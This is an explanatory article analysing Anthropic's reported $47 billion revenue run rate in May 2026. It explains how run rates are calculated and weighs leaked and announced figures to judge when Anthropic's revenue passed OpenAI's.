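# Anthropic's $47 billion revenue run rate and whether it overtook OpenAI in May 2026

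## The two companies, what they sell and what "revenue" can mean

On 28 May 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its run-rate revenue, a measure of its current pace of sales, had passed $47 billion earlier that month. Press reports the next day ranked it ahead of its older rival OpenAI, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) described it as leading in both market value and "reported revenue."

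Neither company published full accounts at the time, so the comparison relied on leaked figures and those the companies chose to release. Judging the comparison requires knowing how each company gets paid and which of several sums "revenue" refers to.

Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. Its product is Claude, a family of language models that answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Anyone can use Claude as a chatbot, but most of the money comes from firms. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) cites the company's prospectus as showing that enterprise customers who pay by usage brought in about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80%. The investment firm InterCapital put the share from all business customers at about 85%.

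Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's early growth came largely from consumers who paid a monthly fee for a better version of ChatGPT, which had made the company a household name after its release in late 2022. When OpenAI announced a funding round on 31 March 2026, it reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and over 50 million subscribers, so about one user in eighteen was paying. Its revenue was $2 billion a month. Business customers supplied a little over 40% of that, and the company expected them to bring in as much as consumers by the end of the year.

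The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* reported in August that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told shareholders that business customers now brought in more revenue than consumers. Consumers therefore probably still supplied around half of OpenAI's revenue in May, compared with perhaps a fifth of Anthropic's.

Much of the competition for business customers is over agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps. Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. For example, when a developer gives it a bug to fix, it reads the code, edits the files, runs the tests and returns the changes for review, according to the research firm Sacra. Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, does similar work on office tasks for people who don't program. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, competes directly with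 Claude Code.

### How customers pay

Both companies charge in two ways. A subscription costs a fixed sum each month, so light and heavy users on the same plan pay the same amount. Under consumption billing, customers pay for the tokens they use, which are the small units of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads and writes. A single question to a chatbot uses few tokens. An agent that works through a large body of code, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again uses a great many, and under consumption billing the customer is charged for every step.

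This matters for projecting revenue. Subscription revenue changes mainly when people sign up or cancel. Consumption revenue also changes when existing customers use the product more or less, or when token prices change, and either can happen within weeks. Friar told OpenAI's shareholders that business customers had moved on from "tokenmaxxing," by which she meant letting staff run up open-ended AI bills, and were now looking at what they got for the money. OpenAI had responded with price cuts. According to Kahn, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to lower its token prices too. Sales can rise or fall very fast under this kind of billing because usage and prices can change without a new contract.

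Anthropic and OpenAI both sell subscriptions, and both charge developers by the token for access to their models. Anthropic sells subscriptions to individuals and firms. OpenAI has also sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026. Their revenue mixes differ, and Anthropic's is weighted heavily towards usage-based charges.

Customers can also buy access to the models either directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the three largest cloud providers, all of which offer Claude alongside their own services. A large firm usually has an account with at least one of them already, so adding Claude takes little paperwork. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a share and passes on the rest. If a customer pays $100, the AI company may record the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense (gross reporting), or record only what it receives after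 that cut (net reporting). Two AI companies whose customers spend the same amount could therefore report quite different revenue.

### Run rate and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a company records for a past quarter or year under accounting rules. A run rate scales up sales from a recent short period to a full year, usually by multiplying the latest month by twelve, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic annualizes its metered sales and its subscriptions separately and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews description that Willison quotes.

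A firm's run rate can be well above its revenue for the year. Suppose a firm's monthly sales rise in even steps from $10 million in January to $20 million in December. Its revenue for the year is $180 million, but its December run rate is $240 million, a third higher, although it has never earned that much in any twelve months. It will earn $240 million the following year if monthly sales stay at December's level, more if they keep rising, and less if they fall.

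The faster a company grows, the wider this gap becomes. If the same firm had gone from $10 million a month to $50 million, again in even steps, it would have earned $360 million in the year and could have announced a run rate of $600 million. Anthropic grew faster than that. By its own statements, its run rate rose fivefold in roughly five months, from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026.

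Very different revenue figures for the same company can all be correct. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), citing documents Bloomberg had seen, reported preliminary second-quarter revenue of more than $11.5 billion and a run rate above $65 billion. Four such quarters would come to about $46 billion. The run rate is higher because it annualizes only the most recent sales, and a company growing this fast sells much more at the end of a quarter than at the start.

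Comparing a run rate with revenue booked over a past period can mislead. Roytburg (2026), in *What's rarer than a unicorn?*, described Anthropic's $47 billion run rate as up from a reported $7 billion "in calendar 2025." The $47 billion is an annual pace as of May, while the $7 billion is a press figure for all of 2025 that predates the prospectus. That comparison implies nearly sevenfold growth, but comparing run rates gives about fivefold. The two companies' latest figures were mismatched in the same way in August, when OpenAI's was a run rate of $40 billion and Anthropic's was a quarter's booked revenue. The website The State of AI pointed out that, of the two, only booked revenue can be checked by an auditor.

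For a company that has multiplied its sales since January, a run rate is a better guide to current size than last year's revenue. But it multiplies everything in the sample, including one-off spending. If a large customer pays for a one-off project in May, a run rate based on that month counts the spending about twelve times. *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO*, from the market-news service Newsquawk, similarly notes that seasonally strong periods can make growth look faster than it is.

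### "Recurring" revenue that customers can stop

Many people call a figure of this kind "ARR," but they mean different things by it. The Information defines annual recurring revenue as the subscription revenue a company expects over the next twelve months, based on its current monthly subscriptions. That name suited older software companies, whose customers signed for a year or more and mostly renewed. Others use ARR to mean "annualized run-rate revenue," according to AI Directory's summary of TechCrunch reporting, and that figure doesn't require customers to have committed to anything. TechCrunch's sources said some AI start-ups stretched the measure further, including one that counted a year-long free pilot which the customer could cancel before paying. The consultancy L.E.K. lists several rival versions of the measure and says the usage-based one can "fluctuate significantly."

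OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its advertising pilot had reached more than $100 million in ARR in under six weeks, although ARR usually describes revenue from subscriptions, not advertising. Even if the pilot had run at $100 million a year from its first day, it would have brought in about $12 million in six weeks.

Anthropic's term, "run-rate revenue," is more careful because it doesn't imply that the sales will recur. Much of the company's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment. Kahn reports from the prospectus that contracts let customers reduce their use, or leave, with little or no notice. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering cheaper tokens to firms that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. At the end of June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue for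 services not yet delivered. That was slightly less than the revenue it booked in the second quarter.

How much this should worry anyone is a matter of judgment. A firm that has built Claude into its daily work is unlikely to drop it without good reason, even if it has no contract. Lily Lyman, a venture capitalist, told Fortune (2025) that the revenue of AI companies in general was "real" but a weaker sign of lasting value than older software subscriptions had been, because those contracts were so hard to win. Her point bears more on how long Anthropic's sales will last than on whether they exceeded OpenAI's in May.

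### Why private companies publish run rates, and what an S-1 adds

A private company in the United States generally has no duty to publish its accounts, so it can release one flattering number and withhold the rest. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is the largest and most recent revenue figure available. Companies usually release it when they sell shares to private investors, in rounds named by successive letters. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic announced its Series G, which raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and gave its run rate as $14 billion. On 28 May it announced its Series H, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and gave its run rate as $47 billion.

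Newsquawk says companies and their bankers publicize such numbers before a stock-market listing to anchor what investors think the company is worth. That is a reason for caution, but not proof that a given number is wrong. The harder problem is that outsiders cannot see how the numbers are calculated. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* made this complaint about private companies' ARR in general, and added that the opacity makes the metric easy for a rival to attack. American accounting rules do not define run rate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that some firms annualize recent revenue and others annualize recent bookings, which are orders they may not yet have delivered. Augment is an interested party because it runs a marketplace for private companies' shares.

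An S-1 is the prospectus a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it sells shares to the public. It must include audited accounts for past years and accounts for the current year so far, which don't need a full audit. It must also describe the risks of the business, which is how the terms on which Anthropic's customers can leave became public. Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so its figures carry more weight than those in a funding announcement.

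The SEC does not vouch for the figures in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The filing's cover carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offense.

Anthropic filed its S-1 confidentially on 1 June 2026, four days after it announced the $47 billion run rate. Garfinkle (2026) wrote in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, "We have no real numbers yet," and a company can withdraw a confidential filing without the public hearing of it. The public version came out on 26 October, and until then outsiders could test the May figure only against leaks.

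OpenAI has also filed confidentially with the SEC, but it was still private in early December 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported in November that the company had given investors that quarterly total. The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and OpenAI has published no accounts to check it against.

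## What Anthropic announced, and how it calculates a run rate

Anthropic gave the $47 billion figure in the second paragraph of its 28 May funding announcement. It didn't say exactly which day its run rate passed that figure. It also didn't mention OpenAI, and the comparison between the two companies came from journalists.

Anthropic had been publishing figures like this for most of a year. In its Series F funding announcement in September 2025, Anthropic (2025) put its run rate at about $1 billion at the start of that year and over $5 billion by August. The Series G announcement followed in February. In April, Anthropic (2026) described a deal with Google and Broadcom for computing capacity and also said that its run rate had passed $30 billion. The most recent figure comes from an amendment to the S-1, which Ehsan (2026) covered the next day in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

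| Date of the figure | Run rate | Where Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | Anthropic, Series F announcement, 2 September 2025 |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | Same announcement |
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Anthropic, Google and Broadcom announcement, 6 April 2026 |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic, Series G announcement, same day |
| 6 April 2026 | over $30 billion | Google and Broadcom announcement, same day |
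| May 2026 | over $47 billion | Anthropic, Series H announcement, 28 May 2026 |
| 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | S-1 amendment, 10 November 2026, as reported by Ehsan |

Before the S-1, Anthropic could choose when to publish a figure, so it could have hidden a bad few weeks. It couldn't have hidden a lasting slump, because that would have lowered the next figure, and every figure is higher than the one before.

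The May figure is also a threshold that Anthropic had passed by the day of the announcement. The April and May figures imply that the run rate was rising by at least about $2 billion a week, so it could have been several billion dollars above $47 billion by then, depending on when in May Anthropic passed that mark.

### What the May statement left out

Anthropic explained the growth briefly, saying that adoption had continued to grow among "global enterprise customers." Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, named Claude Code and Cowork as tools the company was working to improve. Neither statement included a revenue figure for Claude Code or Cowork.

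Earlier announcements gave more detail. In September 2025 Anthropic put Claude Code's run rate at over $500 million, about a tenth of the company's total. By February 2026 the figure was over $2.5 billion, or about 18% of the total, and Anthropic said enterprise use accounted for more than half of Claude Code's revenue. In April Anthropic gave no product figures but said that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million on an annualized basis, up from just over 500 in February. The May statement had neither a product split nor a customer count, so it doesn't show how much of the $33 billion added since February, the period of fastest growth, came from programmers using Claude Code. None of the four announcements gave a revenue figure for Cowork.

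Anthropic also gave no profit figure. In the same statement, it listed new agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon, five more from Google and Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's data centers. A run rate counts only sales and leaves out the cost of that capacity, so a company could report a rising run rate while losing money on every token.

Anthropic didn't say whether its run rate included the share of cloud sales that the providers keep, which is the omission that matters most for the ranking against OpenAI. The day before the announcement, the columnist Karen Kwok wrote in *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story* that Anthropic didn't deduct its partners' cut from its revenue, whereas OpenAI reported its figures after deducting Microsoft's share. Kwok also called the industry's definitions of run-rate revenue "slippery," and Anthropic's statement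 didn't define the term.

### The 28-day formula

On 31 May, Willison (2026) quoted a description of the calculation that Kwok had obtained for Reuters Breakingviews from "a person familiar with the matter." According to that person, Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage and multiplies them by 13. It then multiplies its monthly subscription revenue by 12 and adds the two results.

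That could produce the May figure if, to use invented amounts, customers on consumption billing were charged $3.0 billion over 28 days and subscribers paid $0.667 billion in a month.

- Consumption: $3.0 billion × 13 = $39 billion
- Subscriptions: $0.667 billion × 12 = $8 billion
- Run rate: $39 billion + $8 billion = $47 billion

Thirteen periods of 28 days come to 364 days, so multiplying by 13 doesn't add an extra month. The total is one day short of a year, which makes the consumption part of the example about $0.1 billion too low.

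A 28-day period is also steadier than a calendar month. At the daily sales in the example, multiplying a calendar month's sales by 12 would give $36 billion for a 28-day February and almost $40 billion for March, only because March is longer. A 28-day period always contains four weekends, which is useful because Anthropic's customers mostly use its products at work.

For five months, the only public source for this formula was one unnamed person. Anthropic then published its S-1, which defines the run rate the same way, as 28 days of usage times 13 plus subscriptions times 12, according to the investment newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The first public version of the filing left the run rate blank, and Anthropic filled it in on 10 November. Since the formula leaked in May matches the filing, the $47 billion was very probably calculated this way. The match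 is weaker evidence about the figures for early 2025, when the company may have counted differently.

#### Why the formula lags

When sales are growing quickly, a 28-day average understates the pace of sales at the end of the period. In another invented example, daily consumption sales rise by $1 million every day, from $94 million on the first day to $121 million on the last. Total sales are $3.01 billion, so the formula gives a run rate of about $39 billion, which reflects the pace of sales about two weeks earlier. At the last day's pace, sales over 364 days would come to $44 billion.

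Anthropic's actual growth was at least that steep. Its run rate rose from $30 billion on 6 April to $47 billion at some point in May, which means its daily sales grew by about $1 million to $2 million each day.

If daily sales in the invented case fell from $121 million to $94 million instead of rising, the total and the $39 billion run rate would be the same, even though the pace on the last day would be only $34 billion a year. You can't tell from a single run rate whether a company is growing or shrinking, so the series in the table is more informative than any one entry.

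The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn* argued that companies like to lead with run rate because it "flatters the most recent, fastest month." A growing company's run rate does look high next to its revenue for the past year, but it still understates what the company is earning today.

The run rate depends heavily on the length of the period being annualized. In the same week as Anthropic's announcement, Kwok annualized the first half of 2026, using first-quarter revenue of $4.8 billion and the $10.9 billion that Anthropic expected for the second quarter. The result was about $31 billion, a third less than $47 billion. Kwok called this the conservative approach. It smooths out an unusual month, but Anthropic is growing so fast that the result is a poor guide to its size in May, because January counts as much as June.

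#### What happens if customers leave

Neither part of the formula depends on customers staying. Someone who subscribes in May and cancels in June still adds twelve months of fees to the May run rate. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst named Rolfes described the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual."

Kwok cited Uber as a reason to worry about this. Its technology chief had said that the company used up its full-year AI budget by April. A customer that spends a year's budget in four months adds three times that budget to a run rate. Uber's budget presumably covered more than Claude, and the company might well have decided to spend more. But if it had stuck to the original budget, the run rate would have included a good deal of revenue that Anthropic never received.

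In a more extreme example, an unnamed consultant told Axios that a client had recently spent half a billion dollars in one month because it forgot to limit its employees' use of Claude. Willison (2026), who repeated the story, multiplied the amount by 12 to get $6 billion of extra run rate. If all the spending fell within one 28-day period, Anthropic's multiplier would make it $6.5 billion, about a seventh of the May total. The story is third-hand and it isn't clear which month it refers to, but it shows how much one customer's mistake could add to the run rate.

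The customer counts have the same weakness. If Anthropic annualizes each customer's spending the same way, a firm that spends about $77,000 in four weeks counts as a $1 million-a-year customer.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these limits in its S-1. According to Ehsan, the company warns that its run rate isn't a forecast, that holidays can make it fluctuate, and that nobody has independently verified it. It may also include charges to customers Anthropic later finds in violation of its usage policies. Anthropic included none of these warnings alongside the $47 billion figure in May.

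### Whether to believe a self-reported figure

Some critics objected to the measure without disputing the numbers. Martin Peers wrote in The Information in April that both companies' habit of reporting growth this way was "getting old" and "not exactly what investors need to know." Others doubted that Anthropic's figures were accurate.

The day after the May announcement, Willison defended the figure against doubters. Anthropic had published it in a fundraising announcement, and he argued that lying to investors who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. He added that a lie would probably be exposed, because Anthropic would have to publish its accounts in an S-1 before going public.

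The timing is a good argument against Anthropic having made the number up. The company was four days from its confidential S-1 filing, so its lawyers and accountants were presumably already working through the sales records behind the figure, and inventing one would have been reckless.

Fraud law offers less protection against figures that are accurate but flattering. It punishes false statements, and a company that doesn't define its measure can present its results very favorably without making one. WeWork, the office-rental company, repeatedly claimed to be profitable, but the technology writer Ed Zitron points out that this was true only if one left out some of the costs of doing business. Anthropic's formula turned out to be fairly ordinary, which removes much of this worry. The way the company counts cloud sales could still change the comparison with OpenAI, even if no one has lied.

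In an earlier podcast episode, *Monologue*, Zitron argued that OpenAI and Anthropic used annualized revenue to hide how far they were from their yearly projections. He made a fuller case against Anthropic in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, published in May 2026 after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company expected its first quarterly operating profit. He argued that the company's revenue figures couldn't all be true. The article came out about a week before the $47 billion announcement, so it deals with the earlier run rates.

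The main evidence was a court filing in which Rao stated under oath on 9 March 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was "exceeding $5 billion to date," meaning over the company's whole life. Anthropic was arguing that the government would badly damage its business by labeling it a supply chain risk, so Rao had a strong reason to give the largest true figure. Zitron concluded from this that the real total couldn't have been far above $5 billion.

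The run rates implied a larger sum. Adding up the reported figures month by month from January 2025 to early March 2026 gives about $6.66 billion, according to Zitron, who credited flyingpenguin's blog post *Where's Ed* with collecting them. The post argued that if the total revenue figure was right, the run rates had been 25% to 35% too high.

Anthropic's first-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion, according to a leak. If its lifetime total was about $5 billion, Anthropic would have earned over 90% of it in those three months. Yet The Information had reported revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025 alone. Zitron thought that either the run rates were "completely imaginary" or Rao had understated the company's revenue to a judge by more than $4 billion.

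The 90% figure depends on a mismatch of dates. Rao signed the statement on 9 March, but the first quarter ran to the end of the month. By Zitron's estimate, $2.5 billion of the quarter's revenue, nearly half, came in March, mostly after Rao had signed.

That explains only part of the discrepancy. With $4.5 billion from 2025 and more than $2 billion from January and February, Anthropic's lifetime revenue should have been around $7 billion by early March. "Exceeding $5 billion" would be true of that total, but it would be an odd understatement.

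A more likely explanation is that Rao used the last full set of accounts, which would have ended in December. Sacra's *Anthropic*, drawing on the S-1, gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025, and Cape Fear Advisors found revenue of $197 million for the final quarter of 2024. These add up to almost $4.8 billion, and Anthropic's sales from 2023 and the rest of 2024 would bring the total close to $5 billion. This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the numbers and doesn't assume that anyone lied.

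Zitron also converted the run rates into monthly revenue for early 2026. Dividing $14 billion, $19 billion (given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 3 March) and $30 billion by twelve gave roughly $1.17 billion for January, $1.58 billion for February and $2.5 billion for March. The total, $5.25 billion, was higher than the leaked $4.8 billion. Zitron allowed that the choice of periods might explain the gap, and it probably explains a good part of it. Anthropic announced the $14 billion on 12 February, so the 28 days behind it would have started in the middle of January. Using that figure for all of January overstates the month's revenue, and the same problem affects February and March. The S-1 later put the quarter's booked revenue at $4.731 billion.

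Zitron also suspected that Anthropic might be counting large customers' advance payments as revenue on the day the money arrived, which would have been more damaging if true. If a customer paid $50 million for a year's worth of tokens and the whole payment went into the 28-day total, the formula would turn it into $650 million of run rate. Zitron presented this as a guess and offered no evidence. American accounting rules generally require a company to spread prepaid revenue over the period in which it delivers the service. The first-quarter figure in the S-1 also came within 2% of the leaked one, and the gap should have been much larger if early booking had inflated the leaked number.

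Zitron's argument about profit was stronger. SpaceX had agreed to charge Anthropic a reduced fee for computing capacity in May and June, before the price rose to $1.25 billion a month, and Zitron argued that this made the second quarter look unusually good. Ehsan reports that Anthropic did return to an operating loss in the third quarter. But a discount on computing lowers costs without affecting sales, so it is no reason to doubt the $47 billion run rate.

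Zitron and Willison did agree that S-1 filings would settle the matter. Zitron was eager for both companies to file, and Willison was confident about Anthropic's figures partly because its S-1 was coming. But an S-1 is only an indirect test of a run rate, because the 28 days of sales behind the May figure were never audited separately.

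## Press reports and leaked figures on when Anthropic passed OpenAI

In May 2026, Anthropic had published a current run rate and OpenAI had not. The latest available figure for OpenAI was from the end of March, and no outlet appears to have reported one for May, then or later. Anthropic's $47 billion was so far above OpenAI's March figure that there was little doubt Anthropic was ahead. Working out how large the lead was and when it began requires piecing together announcements and leaks from the whole year.

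### From OpenAI's lead to the April headlines

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still more than twice Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, had said on the record that it topped $20 billion in 2025, compared with Anthropic's $9 billion.

The next OpenAI figure was leaked to The Information, which reported that OpenAI had reached about $25 billion by late February. According to *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue as enterprise demand surges* (Cygnus, 2026), the report cited one person familiar with the figure. Reuters' version of the story, which ran in Hong Kong as The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports*, put Anthropic at roughly $9 billion, which made OpenAI look nearly three times as large. But the $9 billion figure was two months old, and by 3 March Amodei put Anthropic at $19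 billion, which means OpenAI was only about a third larger.

Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* later converted the $2 billion a month that OpenAI announced on 31 March to $24 billion a year. That is less than the leaked figure for February, but sales didn't necessarily fall. A company making $2.08 billion a month has a run rate of $25 billion and would probably still round its monthly revenue to $2 billion.

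Anthropic's announcement on 6 April that its run rate had passed $30 billion led to the first headlines about it overtaking OpenAI. Sherwood News' *Anthropic Hits $30B Revenue Run Rate, Pulls Ahead of OpenAI* compared the $30 billion with OpenAI's $24 billion and described Anthropic as ahead for the first time, "at face value." Both figures came from the companies themselves and were six days apart, so the comparison was better matched than most later ones.

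Anthropic probably passed OpenAI a little earlier. If Anthropic grew at a steady percentage rate between 3 March ($19 billion) and 6 April ($30 billion), it passed $25 billion around 23 March, two months before the May announcement. OpenAI disputed the April figure, arguing that Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales had added about $8 billion. Without that $8 billion, Anthropic would still have been slightly behind OpenAI on 6 April and moved ahead later that month.

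Either date is much sooner than Amodei had expected. In a December 2025 Fortune cover story, he called it "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. Fortune (2026) reprinted the passage on 1 June, next to the $47 billion figure, and called it prophetic.

### OpenAI's run rate in May

The Philadelphia Inquirer accurately described Anthropic's lead after the 28 May announcement as one in "reported revenue". Other coverage of Anthropic overtaking OpenAI was about valuation. At the start of June, The Next Web wrote in the headline of *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* that Anthropic had eclipsed OpenAI in valuation, and Quartz (2026) used a similar phrase in July. Valuation reflects what investors will pay for a company, so Anthropic could have had the higher valuation while still having less revenue than OpenAI.

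The Next Web also stated that Anthropic had passed a $50 billion run rate on the day it filed. Two days later the news digest youraireference.pages.dev (2026), citing CNBC, put the current run rate at $47 billion and said Anthropic had told investors to expect $50 billion by the end of the next month. Outlets seem to have turned the forecast into a fact as they repeated the story. Given its growth rate, Anthropic probably did pass $50 billion in June, so the mistake did little harm.

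OpenAI's run rate was $25 billion in late February, and the next leaked figure was more than $40 billion in mid-August. A straight line between the two gives a crude estimate of about $32 billion for mid-May.

That is almost certainly too high, because much of OpenAI's growth came after June. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff the run rate had risen more than 20% in July alone. According to Quartz, Friar credited the summer's growth to the GPT-5.6 models, Codex and the office agent ChatGPT Work.

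Working backwards from the end of September gives a better estimate of OpenAI's run rate in mid-May. The forecasting site FutureSearch cites reports that the run rate grew by roughly 70% in the third quarter and was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. Dividing $50 billion by 1.7 gives about $29 billion at the end of June. A straight line from $24 billion in late March to $29 billion in late June puts the mid-May figure at about $27 billion.

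Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the 70% to Brockman at a Wall Street Journal conference but calls it "annualised growth." If Brockman had meant 70% a year, the run rate would have grown by only about 14% in the quarter, to around $44 billion in June. OpenAI's booked revenue rules that out. The company told investors that it booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*. Four such quarters come to $26.8 billion.

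That last sum is also the best single check on the May estimate, because the midpoint of the second quarter falls in the middle of May. The three methods give:

- Straight line from late February to mid-August: about $32 billion
- Straight line from late March to late June, using the 70% growth figure: about $27 billion
- Second-quarter revenue times four: about $27 billion

The two lower estimates come from separate leaks, so their agreement is some evidence that they are right. A remark by Friar also fits them. On 29 July she told employees that annualized recurring revenue in July had "already exceeded the total for the second quarter," as Quartz put it. She probably meant that OpenAI had added more annualized revenue in July than in the whole second quarter, since a year's worth of sales at July's pace would exceed one quarter's revenue at almost any company. On the estimates above, OpenAI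 added about $5 billion in the second quarter and at least $6 billion in July.

Anthropic's run rate in May was probably about $20 billion higher than OpenAI's, or about $15 billion higher on the estimate most favorable to OpenAI. OpenAI's August figure shows that Anthropic was ahead, without any need to interpolate. OpenAI's run rate was only a little over $40 billion that month, after its fastest growth of the year so far. It could have been above $47 billion in May only if sales had then dropped sharply and recovered, but by every account they rose throughout.

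### From August to the end of November

Bloomberg published new revenue figures for both companies within five days in mid-August. On 13 August it reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI's figure was above $40 billion. OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS covered that report before the newer Anthropic figure was out and compared the $40 billion with Anthropic's $47 billion from May, so the gap appeared to be $7 billion.

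On 17 August Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which put its apparent lead over OpenAI at $25 billion. OODA Loop's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* attributes the figure to one person familiar with the matter, who said Anthropic had given it to investors in its regular updates. A figure given to investors is more reliable than an insider's guess, but this one was still leaked, and Anthropic chose what to include in the update.

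OpenAI gained ground over the next six weeks. Its run rate was nearly $50 billion by the end of September, while Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's was about $71 billion. That made Anthropic's run rate a little over 40% larger than OpenAI's, down from around 75% larger in May. OpenAI's reported quarterly revenue of $10 billion supports its run-rate figures. If its run rate climbed from $29 billion to $50 billion over the quarter, it averaged about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter.

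In early December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had ended November at roughly $50 billion, about where it had been two months earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, writes that the Journal attributed this at least partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, adds that insiders said customers hadn't increased their spending.

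Accounts of the same report differ on which target OpenAI missed. Forlini writes that the run rate was about 20% below internal expectations, which would mean OpenAI had planned to be at around $62 billion by then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) applies the shortfall, "nearly 20%," to the company's performance for the quarter. The summaries don't settle whether the Journal's sources meant a target for the quarter or one for the end of November.

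OpenAI didn't dispute the figure in its comments to Fortune. It said its run rate from enterprise customers had doubled in the third quarter, and a spokesperson described advertising as "scaling rapidly." The enterprise claim is compatible with the Journal's report because the third quarter ended just before the plateau began.

The most recent Anthropic figure, about $81 billion at the end of October, comes from the second amendment to the S-1. It is unaudited, but it has the legal weight of a prospectus, which no OpenAI run rate has had. Ehsan calculated that Anthropic grew about 14% in October. In the filing, Anthropic warned that growth would slow, possibly sharply.

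(Landymore also gives $81 billion as the amount Anthropic raised in its stock-market listing. That is a coincidence, and the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

The table sets each OpenAI figure beside the Anthropic figure closest to it in date.

| Date | OpenAI's run rate | Source for OpenAI | Anthropic's run rate | Source for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | Friar, on the record | about $9 billion | Company statement |
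| Late February 2026 | about $25 billion | One unnamed person, via The Information | $19 billion (3 March) | Amodei |
| 31 March | $24 billion | Company statement of $2 billion a month | over $30 billion (6 April) | Company statement |
| Mid-May | about $27 billion | None reported; interpolated | over $47 billion | Company statement |
| Mid-August | over $40 billion | Unnamed people, via Bloomberg | over $65 billion (end of July) | Investor update, leaked to Bloomberg |
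| End of September | nearly $50 billion | Press reports cited by FutureSearch | about $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation |
| End of November | about $50 billion | Unnamed people, via The Wall Street Journal | about $81 billion (31 October) | S-1 amendment |

Anthropic's lead at the last of these dates is about $31 billion. The two figures are a month apart, but that matters less than usual because OpenAI's run rate barely changed in October or November.

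### How much the comparisons can bear

When two companies are growing this quickly, comparing figures from different dates understates the company with the older figure. The Reuters story in March and PYMNTS's comparison in August both made Anthropic look much smaller than it was. The May comparison instead understated OpenAI. It set Anthropic's $47 billion against OpenAI's $24 billion from March, suggesting a lead of $23 billion when the lead was probably nearer $20 billion. The error is small because OpenAI grew slowly that spring.

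A forecast can distort the comparison even more than an old figure. On 26 November the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared Anthropic's $81 billion with the roughly $70 billion that OpenAI's run rate was "headed to," a gap of about $11 billion, and concluded that the two companies were neck and neck overall. About a week later the Journal's report put OpenAI at $50 billion and the gap at nearly three times Parekh's.

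Differences in how the companies calculate run rate are probably a smaller problem. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini its formula, and Forlini warns that leaked figures from AI start-ups often rely on non-standard measures, sometimes annualizing a single day's revenue. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* cites reporting by The Information that both companies annualize recent sales in roughly similar ways. Landymore writes that OpenAI adds active subscriptions to a projection from recent usage, which also sounds a lot like Anthropic's method. The companies differ more over which sales they count.

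#### One leak, many headlines

In August, the $40 billion figure for OpenAI's run rate appeared in many outlets, nearly all of which took it from a Bloomberg story citing unnamed people. Their wording differed. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) described the milestone as still to come, while Benzinga wrote that OpenAI had already passed it. Axios then attributed the claim to the company, writing that "OpenAI says it's on track to exceed $40 billion," although OpenAI had declined to comment on the Bloomberg story.

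The same thing happened to the November figure. Forlini and Landymore both credit The Wall Street Journal, but EconoTimes gives no source, so a reader could easily mistake its report for independent confirmation. OpenAI's reported run rates for the period since March come from a handful of leaks, however many articles repeat them.

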